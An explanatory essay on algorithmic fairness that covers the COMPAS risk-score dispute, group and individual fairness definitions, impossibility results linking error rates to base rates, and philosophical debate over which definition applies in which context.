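# Choosing Among Conflicting Fairness Definitions in Machine Learning

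## What the competing fairness definitions measure

Courts, banks, employers and welfare offices use machine learning systems to score or select people, such as defendants who may commit another crime, borrowers who may not repay, or applicants worth an interview. Developers train these systems on records of past cases to predict a recorded outcome, called the target, in new ones. A system's mistakes may fall more heavily on one group than on another. To check for that, researchers have written fairness definitions, which are mathematical conditions that a system's outputs must meet to count as fair. Undark's *To Reform Criminal Justice, Design a Racist Algorithm?* reports that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 21 definitions and Richard Berk's group at the University of Pennsylvania lists six. Several of the best known cannot all hold at once except in special cases.

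The problem is older than machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers debated how to test for unfair discrimination quantitatively. The debate had largely faded by the end of the 1970s, with little clarity about when one notion of fairness should take precedence over another. It resumed in 2016 over a score that American courts were using.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial risk score from the company Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. The company derived it from 137 questions, answered by the defendant or from criminal records, none of which was about race. Each defendant gets a number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Judges received the scores in Broward County, Florida, when deciding whom to release before trial, and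 in Wisconsin at sentencing.

In its May 2016 article *Machine Bias*, ProPublica accused the COMPAS risk score of bias against Black defendants. The article opens with two arrests. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, together worth $80, and dropped them when the child's mother came running. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. Borden's risk score was 8 and Prater's was 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

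ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the error rates of COMPAS risk scores for Black and white defendants. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor matters, and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have been labeled low risk, at 48 percent compared with 28 percent of Black reoffenders.

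Northpointe measured how many of the defendants with a given score reoffended. By that measure, Black and white defendants look nearly alike. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalysed the Broward data and found that 60 percent of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended, against 61 percent of Black defendants. The rates were roughly as close at every other score. The company's summary of its rebuttal, Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, attributes the reporters' conclusion to statistics that ignored base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here reoffending.

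Neither side denied the other's central figures. ProPublica agreed that about 60 percent of the people labeled higher-risk went on to commit new crimes, regardless of race. Northpointe called the gap in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. They did disagree over details, such as ProPublica's decision to merge medium and high scores. When Northpointe objected, the reporters replied in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the stricter cut-off widened the racial gap, so that Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to carry the label. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica quoted, attributed the disagreement to perspective, saying the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and could still be biased from a defendant's.

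### The confusion matrix

Both sides calculate their results from the confusion matrix, a table that compares a system's predictions with what happened. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example with 1,000 women on parole. The system flags the women it expects to "fail", which means being arrested again.

| | Flagged as likely to fail | Not flagged |
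|---|---|---|
| Failed on parole | 300 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) |
| Succeeded on parole | 200 (false positives) | 300 (true negatives) |

The base rate of failure is 500 out of 1,000, or 50 percent. Four more measures follow from the same cells:

- The selection rate is the share of everyone whom the system flags: (300 + 200) / 1,000 = 50 percent.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among those who succeeded: 200 / (200 + 300) = 40 percent.
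- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share missed among those who failed: 200 / (300 + 200) = 40 percent.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged women who did fail: 300 / (300 + 200) = 60 percent.

For the men, Berk and colleagues double the top row and leave the bottom row unchanged, which gives 600 true positives, 400 false negatives, 200 false positives and 300 true negatives. This raises the base rate of failure to 67 percent. The FPR and FNR stay at 40 percent, but precision rises to 600 / 800, or 75 percent, and the selection rate rises to 53 percent. Flags are therefore correct for 75 percent of flagged men and 60 percent of flagged women, even though men and women with the same outcome are misclassified at the same rate.

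The Broward County data have the same structure. These are the measures that follow from the counts ProPublica published, with medium and high scores together as the flag:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

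The reporters and the company divided by different totals. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, 805 were labeled higher risk, which gives the 45 percent. Of the 2,174 Black defendants labeled higher risk, 1,369 had a new arrest, which gives the 63 percent. Both figures are correct and come from the same table, but they are easy to confuse. ProPublica itself used the wrong denominator when it wrote, in its reply to the company, that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified". Among defendants labeled higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest, so the disparity is reversed on this measure.

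Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in how the reporters assembled their two-year datasets, so the counts are safer as an illustration of the measures than as an exact record of reoffending in Broward County.

Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the person being assessed depends on whether selection brings a penalty or a benefit. A false positive can mean nights in jail for a defendant. In hiring, a false negative harms the qualified applicant whom the system rejects. Even a high risk score can lead to either a penalty or a benefit. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the US federal courts built their Post Conviction Risk Assessment to guide efforts at reducing risk, so a high score there may bring help instead of a penalty.

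### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most group fairness definitions require one or two of these measures to be equal across groups. They fall into three families. Here, *A* is a person's group, *Y* is the actual outcome and *Ŷ* is the system's yes-or-no output.

Independence means that the output is statistically unrelated to the group: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A*) is the same whatever *A* is. Its main form, demographic parity (also called statistical parity), requires equal selection rates. COMPAS missed it by a wide margin, flagging 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants in Broward County. Because the condition doesn't involve *Y*, anyone can check it without trusting the records of who reoffended or repaid. For the same reason, it doesn't limit who gets selected within each group. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) observe that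 a business can keep the proportions right and still treat individuals blatantly unfairly, for example by dealing with the "wrong" members of a minority, perhaps to prove a point about the group. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to motivate for predicting reoffending.

Separation requires that *Ŷ* be unrelated to *A* among people with the same *Y*, so the output may differ between groups only as far as the actual outcomes do. For yes-or-no decisions, this is equalized odds: equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Brisha Borden, who did not reoffend, could complain under this definition that among people who did not reoffend, those who were Black were nearly twice as likely to get the label. Some definitions require only half of equalized odds. Equality of opportunity,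 for instance, requires equal false negative rates, meaning that people who have the outcome stand the same chance of selection in each group. For scores, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend do too.

Sufficiency reverses the condition, requiring that the actual outcome be unrelated to group among people with the same output. Knowing someone's group then adds nothing to what the output reveals about their risk. One form of sufficiency is predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups. COMPAS came close to predictive parity by race but not by sex. In Broward County, 47.5 percent of women labeled high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with that label, so a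 high-risk woman could complain that the label exaggerated her danger. ProPublica noted that Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use. Predictive parity considers only the people a system flags, while full sufficiency also covers everyone else. Among Broward defendants labeled low-risk, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants reoffended, a somewhat larger gap than the racial gap among those labeled high-risk.

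Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every value of a score. For example, 60 percent of the people with a risk score of 0.6 in each group must have the outcome. Calibration addresses the complaint of a defendant whose score of seven indicates a lower risk than another defendant's seven, although the judge reads both alike. Kleinberg and colleagues also argue for calibration because an uncalibrated score gives decision-makers an incentive to treat people with identical scores differently according to their group. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10 and are not presented as probabilities, so the score's defenders showed a weaker property, that each rank corresponds to about the same reoffending rate in both groups. Sufficiency requires only this weaker property.

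A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the scores above it may be distributed differently in each group. Suppose a court flags everyone with a risk score of 0.6 or more. In the first group, 100 people score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6; in the second, 20 score 0.9 and 180 score 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, 150 of the 200 people flagged in the first group reoffend, a precision of 75 percent, compared with 126 of 200 in the second, or 63 percent.

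Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved that separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, as they did in Broward County, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Both families of definitions also depend on the target. COMPAS predicts a new arrest, and Corbett-Davies et al. warn that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests for the same conduct. If police arrest someone labelled higher-risk for an offence they would have overlooked elsewhere, the confusion matrix counts the label as a correct prediction. Comparing error rates or precision within that matrix cannot reveal the problem.

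### Definitions that compare individuals

Group definitions compare averages, so a model can satisfy them and still give an individual reason to complain. Robert Cannon, arrested for shoplifting in Broward County with one earlier petty theft on his record, received a risk score of 6. James Rivelli, also arrested for shoplifting, had a record of aggravated assault, drug trafficking and two thefts, and received a 3. Cannon could complain, without mentioning any group, that someone whose record was no better than his was treated better.

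Dwork and colleagues formalized this kind of complaint as individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task receive similar treatment. Their definition starts from a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people, close to 0 for people who are alike in the relevant respects and close to 1 for people who are very different. The system gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the gap between two people's probabilities may not exceed the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. Within that limit, a lender can pursue any goal, including profit. Dwork and colleagues show that finding the best permitted rule is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

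This definition can't be applied until someone supplies the distance. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organization might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying its availability is among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with two job applicants who each have a year of relevant experience, one with a bachelor's degree and one with a master's. It isn't obvious how far apart they are. For a large population, according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), writing a suitable distance could be completely infeasible. The difficulty is as much moral as practical. Age was the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score in the reporters' analysis, so whether Borden at 18 and Prater at 41 count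 as similar depends a good deal on whether being young ought to count against a person. Someone has to answer that question to define the distance function, which only records their answer.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a prediction counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. A defendant who believes he would have got a lower score if he were white is objecting to a violation of this definition. To test for one, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing which characteristics affect which others, along with background factors that nobody observes. The analyst infers the person's background factors from the available data, changes the group in the equations, and calculates what the other characteristics and the prediction would have been.

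Their example is a car insurer. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, and that people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges them, even without using race. In a simple linear version, let the preference for red be *X* = α*A* + β*U*, where *A* is race and *U* is aggressiveness, and let accidents depend on *U* only. Then *U* = (*X* − α*A*) / β, so an insurer that includes race can subtract the part of the preference that comes from it and price on aggressiveness. Dropping race from the data, probably the first remedy most people think of, leaves the unfair charge in place.

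Counterfactual fairness also addresses whether the target itself is fair, which separation and sufficiency do not. If prejudiced employers turn away qualified people of one race, and some of those people later default on loans because they are out of work, race is among the causes of default. Kusner and colleagues conclude that a lender should predict from factors that race does not influence, rather than base decisions on predicted default as it stands, though this may reduce accuracy.

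The method takes a causal model as given. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a later paper from the inventors of the definition, again lists one among the prerequisites. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), users must also choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world before they can say what the definition requires. The choice cannot be made from data alone, since two causal models can fit the same data equally well and lead to opposite verdicts on fairness, as Kilbertus (2021) illustrates in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. If the model omits a hidden factor that accounts for part of the link between race and red cars, the insurer subtracts the wrong amount, and a price that passed the test is still unfair to drivers.

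Kilbertus treats all such criteria only as candidates that may each capture part of what some people consider fair in a given context. In a context-sensitive approach, whoever is responsible for a system chooses a definition for one particular use, based on how selection affects people, which mistakes harm them most and how far the target can be trusted. An adaptive framework is a procedure for making this choice and revising it when the evidence, people's values or the conditions of use change.

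## Testing whether the definitions conflict in a given case

Those responsible for a system have to choose between fairness definitions only where the definitions conflict. They can calculate whether the definitions conflict in a given case, and the result depends on how much the groups' base rates differ and how well the system predicts.

### An equation that ties error rates to the base rate

For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova derives the conflict from an equation that follows from the confusion matrix and holds within every group. The derivation of this equation starts with a group of *N* people with base rate *p*.

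1. Of the *pN* people who have the outcome, the system flags all except the share it misses, which leaves *pN* × (1 − FNR) true positives.
2. A share PPV of the flags are true positives and the rest are false positives, so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true positive.
3. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

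*N* cancels, which leaves:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of the outcome in the group. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, only this factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The derivation doesn't depend on how the flags were produced, so it applies to a judge's decisions as well as a model's, provided there is at least one true positive.

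Suppose a lender flags applicants who are likely to default, and two groups of 1,000 applicants have base rates of 50 and 20 percent. The lender's model has error rates of 20 percent in both groups. The last column shows what happens if the lender then requires equal precision.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B at 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 | 40 |
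| False positives | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |

With equal error rates, 80 percent of flags in group A are correct, compared with 50 percent in group B. To raise group B's precision to 80 percent without missing more defaulters, only 40 of its 200 flags can be wrong. That lowers its false positive rate to 40 / 800, or 5 percent, which matches the equation (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05). Applicants who would have repaid are now four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

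The other ways the lender could try to equalize precision are worse. If group B's false positive rate stays at 20 percent, the model produces 160 false positives there. Precision of 80 percent would then require 640 true positives, but the group has only 200 defaulters. If the lender instead lowers group A's precision to 50 percent while still catching 400 defaulters, the model produces 400 false positives, which means it flags 80 percent of the people in group A who would have repaid.

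Equal precision and equal error rates can coexist at different base rates if the system makes no false positives. For example, a model that never flags anyone wrongly and misses 30 percent of defaulters in each group has perfect precision and equal error rates in both. The other exception is a model whose flags are all wrong, which is useless. Even with no false positives, full sufficiency still fails, because with the base rates above, 23 percent of the unflagged applicants in group A would default, compared with 7 percent in group B.

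The equation can also be applied to the Broward County figures. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants (63 and 28 percent), it would have labeled about 27 percent of the white defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 45 percent of their Black counterparts. Most of the gap that ProPublica found in false positive rates would therefore have remained. These rates are mathematically consistent, but COMPAS may have been incapable of reaching them, because catching more of the white reoffenders would have required a lower cut-off for white defendants, which usually reduces precision.

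Moving a shared cut-off does not remove the conflict either. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity at every cut-off of four or higher, but that both error rates stayed unequal across the range, including at the cut-off of seven that some critics of ProPublica preferred. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a score that is calibrated by construction and two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. At any shared cut-off, the 50 percent group has a higher false positive rate and the 30 percent group has a higher false negative rate. A separate cut-off for each group can equalize the error rates, but then two people with the same estimated risk may get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

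Adjusting a system to fix one gap can open another. In the invented parole example from Berk and colleagues, 57 percent of unflagged men and 40 percent of unflagged women failed on parole. When they retune the system so that this figure is 40 percent for both, the false negative rates, which had been equal, become 20 percent for men and 40 percent for women.

### The theorem for risk scores

Many systems output a score and leave the cut-off to someone else. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three fairness conditions for scores. The first is calibration within groups. The other two require the groups to have equal average scores among people who have the outcome (balance for the positive class) and among people who don't (balance for the negative class). Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect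 prediction, meaning that what the system knows about each person determines the outcome with certainty.

The proof is short. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.3, then 30 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of the people in a group who have the outcome and *x* the average of those who do not. Then

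*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or equivalently *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

The balance conditions require both groups to have the same *x* and the same *y*. With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, *x* has to equal both 1 − *y* and a quarter of 1 − *y*. That is possible only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. A less accurate score can't meet all the conditions. If defaulters average 0.8 in both groups, for example, the people who repay average 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B.

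Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the designer knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of characteristics. The conflict therefore arises even when the probabilities are exact, and a better training method cannot remove it. New information about people can shrink it, but only by bringing predictions closer to certainty.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions together, but they don't guarantee that a useful model will do so. The simplest score that meets them gives everybody the base rate, so a lender can't use it to distinguish between applicants. A useful model can still make more errors in one group, perhaps because the lender has less data on it, but with equal base rates that gap is not mathematically unavoidable. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their result, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires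 nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. A tolerance (the largest gap that still counts as fair) can therefore absorb a small conflict but not a large one.

### Why any two of the three families conflict

Both results concern the conflict between separation and sufficiency. Independence also conflicts with each of these. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) derive all three conflicts from the law of total expectation, which states that a group's average equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by subgroup size. In each case, the groups have different base rates, *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ.

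Independence and separation. A group's selection rate is *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

gap in selection rates = (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

For the lender with equal error rates, the gap between the groups' flagging rates is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 (50 versus 32 percent). Independence requires this gap to be zero. Since the base rates differ, that happens only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. The system then flags people who have the outcome no more often than people who don't, so it is no better than flagging at random. The same argument applies to scores when it is repeated at every cut-off.

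Independence and sufficiency can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates. Independence requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups, and sufficiency requires the share of people with the outcome at a given score to be the same in both. For example, if a system flags 30 percent of each group, and 80 percent of flagged people and 10 percent of unflagged people in each group have the outcome, then both base rates are 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 percent. Perfect prediction is not an exception, because a perfect system flags each group at its own base rate.

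To check whether separation and sufficiency conflict, we can replace each score with the share of people at that score who have the outcome. The new score is calibrated. If the original satisfied separation, the new score also has the same average in both groups among people with the outcome, and the same average in both groups among people without it. The equation of Kleinberg and colleagues then applies, so only a perfect score can satisfy both definitions.

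Forcing independence on groups with different base rates also reduces accuracy. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites an earlier proof that any system with equal selection rates must then make large errors in at least one group. Even if a lender knew exactly who would default, flagging 350 people in each group would miss at least 150 defaulters in group A and flag at least 150 people in group B who would have repaid.

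These results assume that the outcome is yes or no. With three or more categories, an informative system can satisfy both independence and separation. Suppose half of one group will commit a serious offence and the rest will commit none, while everyone in the other group will commit a minor offence. A court that flags every future serious offender, half of the future minor offenders and nobody else will flag 50 percent of each group.

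### The same conflict in the testing literature

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how researchers on educational and employment tests met this conflict decades earlier. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if a single prediction line for everyone gave predictions that were consistently too high or too low for some group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such bias against Black students, although larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted their grades.

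Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet Cleary's standard and still produce unequal error rates when base rates differed. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. This ratio equals (1 − FNR) / PPV. With equal error rates, the lender's model above fails Thorndike's criterion because the ratio is 1 in group A and 1.6 in group B. It passes once group B's precision is 80 percent.

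In the same year, Richard Darlington expressed each competing standard as a formula for the correlation between group and test score. Suppose actual performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group and 0.5 with test score. Cleary's standard then requires the correlation between group and score to be 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, while Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third standard, which corresponds to separation when the variables follow a normal distribution, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a fourth, close to demographic parity, requires zero. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards are incompatible unless the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is uncorrelated with group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later.

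Other modern definitions soon followed. Nancy Cole proposed equality of opportunity in 1973, and Robert Linn described predictive parity that year without endorsing it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equalized odds and rejected it, partly because they believed it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that this reasoning was flawed; the lender's model is a counterexample. Research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately after that. The researchers had worked out which standards conflicted, but several had concluded that choosing between them depended on values, which statistics could not supply.

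### Whether a longer checklist would help

Smola and Smola's main result is that no finite checklist of fairness definitions can certify a system as fair while the groups' data differ. Testing a system against as many definitions as possible may therefore not avoid the need to choose among them.

A fairness criterion can be treated as a comparison of averages. It assigns each person a number calculated from their data, and the groups pass if their averages are equal. For demographic parity, the number is 1 for people whom the system flags and 0 for everyone else. Groups can pass one criterion and fail another. Suppose that everyone in one group is 40 years old, and that half of the other group are 20 and the rest are 60. The groups pass a criterion of equal average age but fail one that compares the share of people under 30. Requiring the groups to pass more criteria reduces the ways they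 can still differ, but does not eliminate them.

The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the groups pass it when the arrow is at right angles to it. A finite list of directions cannot cover the whole space, so a nonzero arrow can be at right angles to all of them. The arrow's own direction is then a criterion that the groups fail. Smola and Smola also show that such groups exist for every finite list, as long as the data can take infinitely many values. Unlike the impossibility results, the Pokémon theorem does not require unequal base rates. It also concerns whether passing certain tests is enough, rather than whether a system can pass them together.

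The theorem's weakness is that its extra "fairness" criterion can be any statistical difference between the groups, including one with no moral weight. Suppose a lender treats men and women alike by every measure so far, but women more often apply on a Tuesday and the application form records the day. The groups then fail a criterion, although nobody has grounds for complaint. Smola and Smola concede in an appendix that whether a detected difference matters for a particular decision depends on the use case. In the basic version of the theorem, the failed criterion also depends only on the groups' data, so the groups would fail it under any model, even one that approved everybody. The failure is therefore no evidence against the model in use.

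The theorem also doesn't prevent an auditor from verifying a chosen definition. For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, demographic parity requires one equality and equalized odds requires two, and an auditor with enough data can check them completely. A small number of criteria can also capture most of the difference between real groups. Smola and Smola used the directions in which the data varied most as criteria, rather than familiar fairness definitions, and measured how much of the squared difference between groups remained. Reducing the remainder to 10 percent took two directions in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in a standard income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data.

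The theorem supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. An auditor who reports that a system passed five tests still has to explain why those five were the right ones. Smola and Smola similarly suggest that a court might give priority to equal error rates, and an employer to equal selection rates.

### A procedure for testing a particular system

The calculations need only a spreadsheet.

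1. Collect the four counts of the confusion matrix for each group, at the cut-off the organisation plans to use, from cases that the developers did not use for training. For a score, also count the people and the outcomes at each score value.

2. Compute the base rates and the margin of error on the gap between them. For base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the 95 percent margin is about 4 percentage points either way with 1,000 people per group, and about 13 with 100. The recorded rates may themselves be wrong: *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a finding that resampling hiring data to equalize base rates gave an appearance of parity, while data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10 percent.

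3. Choose a precision and a false negative rate that the use requires, and put them into Chouldechova's equation for each group. The difference between the two false positive rates is the gap that equal precision and equal false negative rates would force. For the lender it is 15 points. At a precision of 95 percent it would be about 3 points, and with base rates of 5 and 3 percent it would be under half a point even at the original precision. The ratio between the two false positive rates does not shrink as precision improves, however. It always equals the ratio between the groups' odds, which is four to one for the lender, so the analyst should report both figures.

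4. Multiply the gap in base rates by (1 − FNR − FPR) to find the gap in selection rates that equal error rates would force.

5. Compare these forced gaps with the gaps in the system as it stands.

| Result | What it means for the choice |
|---|---|
| The base rates are equal, within the margin of error | No definition has to give way. Any gap in error rates or precision has another cause, and the organisation can ask the developers to find and reduce it. |
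| The base rates differ, but the forced gaps are within the tolerance | The organisation can ask for the definitions together, as approximate requirements, and check whether the model can meet them. |
| The base rates differ and the forced gaps exceed the tolerance | The organisation has to choose. The computed rates show which people would bear the cost of each option. |
| The system's present gaps are larger than the forced ones | The equations do not require the excess. Better data on one group or different cut-offs may reduce it, so the organisation should try these before it accepts a trade-off. |

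## Whether one definition is right or the context decides

When base rates differ and the forced gaps are too large to accept, an organisation has to give up at least one definition. Philosophers disagree about whether doing so sacrifices any fairness. Some hold that most of the definitions are not requirements of fairness, so a system can fail them without wronging anyone. Others hold that different definitions can be requirements in different settings, depending on how people use the predictions.

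### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) describes a clearly fair predictor and then checks which fairness definitions it fails. Each person in a population randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the labeled chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

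Room A contains 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels indicate, these are the results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
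| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden collects eleven statistical criteria from the literature. The predictor violates ten of them, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups. The impossibility results can't explain these violations, because the base rates are equal.

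A fair predictor must meet every necessary condition of fairness. This predictor is fair but fails ten of the conditions, so those ten are not necessary. Hedden adds that the predictor is perfectly fair, so the violations are not even small unfairnesses outweighed by some other merit. At most, a violation is evidence of a different fault, such as a hidden reliance on group membership. The example also works without coins. Someone could take any calibrated predictor of reoffending, randomly assign the people it scores to two rooms, and find the same violations.

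This defeats the claim that a fair predictor must satisfy equalized odds, or any of the other nine, for every way of dividing people into groups. Extending the result to race and sex requires the premise that fairness requires nothing between racial groups that it doesn't also require between rooms. Hedden grants that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room A and being there doesn't change anyone's coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone reject the premise. They think background injustice can give us reasons to care about unequal performance that would not apply "in every logically possible world". Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply to Hedden that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The coin case therefore doesn't refute a definition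 that covers only groups with a history of disadvantage, but supporters of such a definition still have to explain why that history should require equal error rates in particular.

Hedden defends calibration because, without it, the same score is evidence of different risks in different groups. He doesn't think calibration is enough, and his example can be adapted to show why. Suppose a predictor read the labels in room A but gave everyone in room B a score of 0.5. It would still be calibrated, because half the coins in room B land heads. But it would ignore people's labels merely because they were in room B.

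Calibration can also conflict with the idea that a predictor should ignore group membership. If the coins had no labels, but every coin in room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B had a 0.3 chance, only a predictor that used the room could be calibrated. Hedden would be inclined to let it use the room.

### Borderline cases and equal error rates

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are all close to 0.5. An error rate is an average that includes people far from the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the decision-maker treats people. Ian Ayres discussed this problem, called infra-marginality, in 2002 in connection with police practices, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) brought it into the debate about algorithms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. On their view, a fair system treats marginal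 cases alike, so the least suspicious Black person it flags should be as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that formal definitions can hurt the groups they are meant to protect. In their example of college admissions, several popular definitions produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than the college could get by pursuing those two goals directly. One definition requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. This objection is strong if admissions policies should be judged by their results, but weaker if applicants are owed a certain kind of treatment whatever the results.

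Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates give nobody grounds for complaint. He imagines a teacher grading papers that each deserve an A or a B. Section 1 of the course has 20 A papers and 10 B papers, and section 2 has 10 A papers and 20 B papers. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. A B is therefore correct 80 percent of the time in both sections. But 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 got a B (10 percent), compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40 percent). Filbert, who wrote one of those four, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

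Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper by the same rubric there. Long argues that people have a fairness complaint about a disparity only if it gives them a reason to prefer belonging to another group, and that a disparity nobody has such a complaint about is not enough to make a procedure unfair. He then supposes that the teacher had graded section 1 a little more harshly, giving 12 Bs, of which 3 were wrong. The false positive rate there would be 15 percent, still well below 40 percent, but Filbert should now prefer section 2.

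The argument depends on its first step, that Filbert would have done no better in the other section. If the teacher looks only at the papers, the error rates can differ (apart from chance) only because the A papers in section 2 are harder to tell from B papers. Filbert's paper would be just as hard to recognise as an A in section 1. But if the teacher marked down borderline papers because students in section 2 usually write weaker ones, the same paper might have earned an A in section 1, and Filbert would have grounds to complain.

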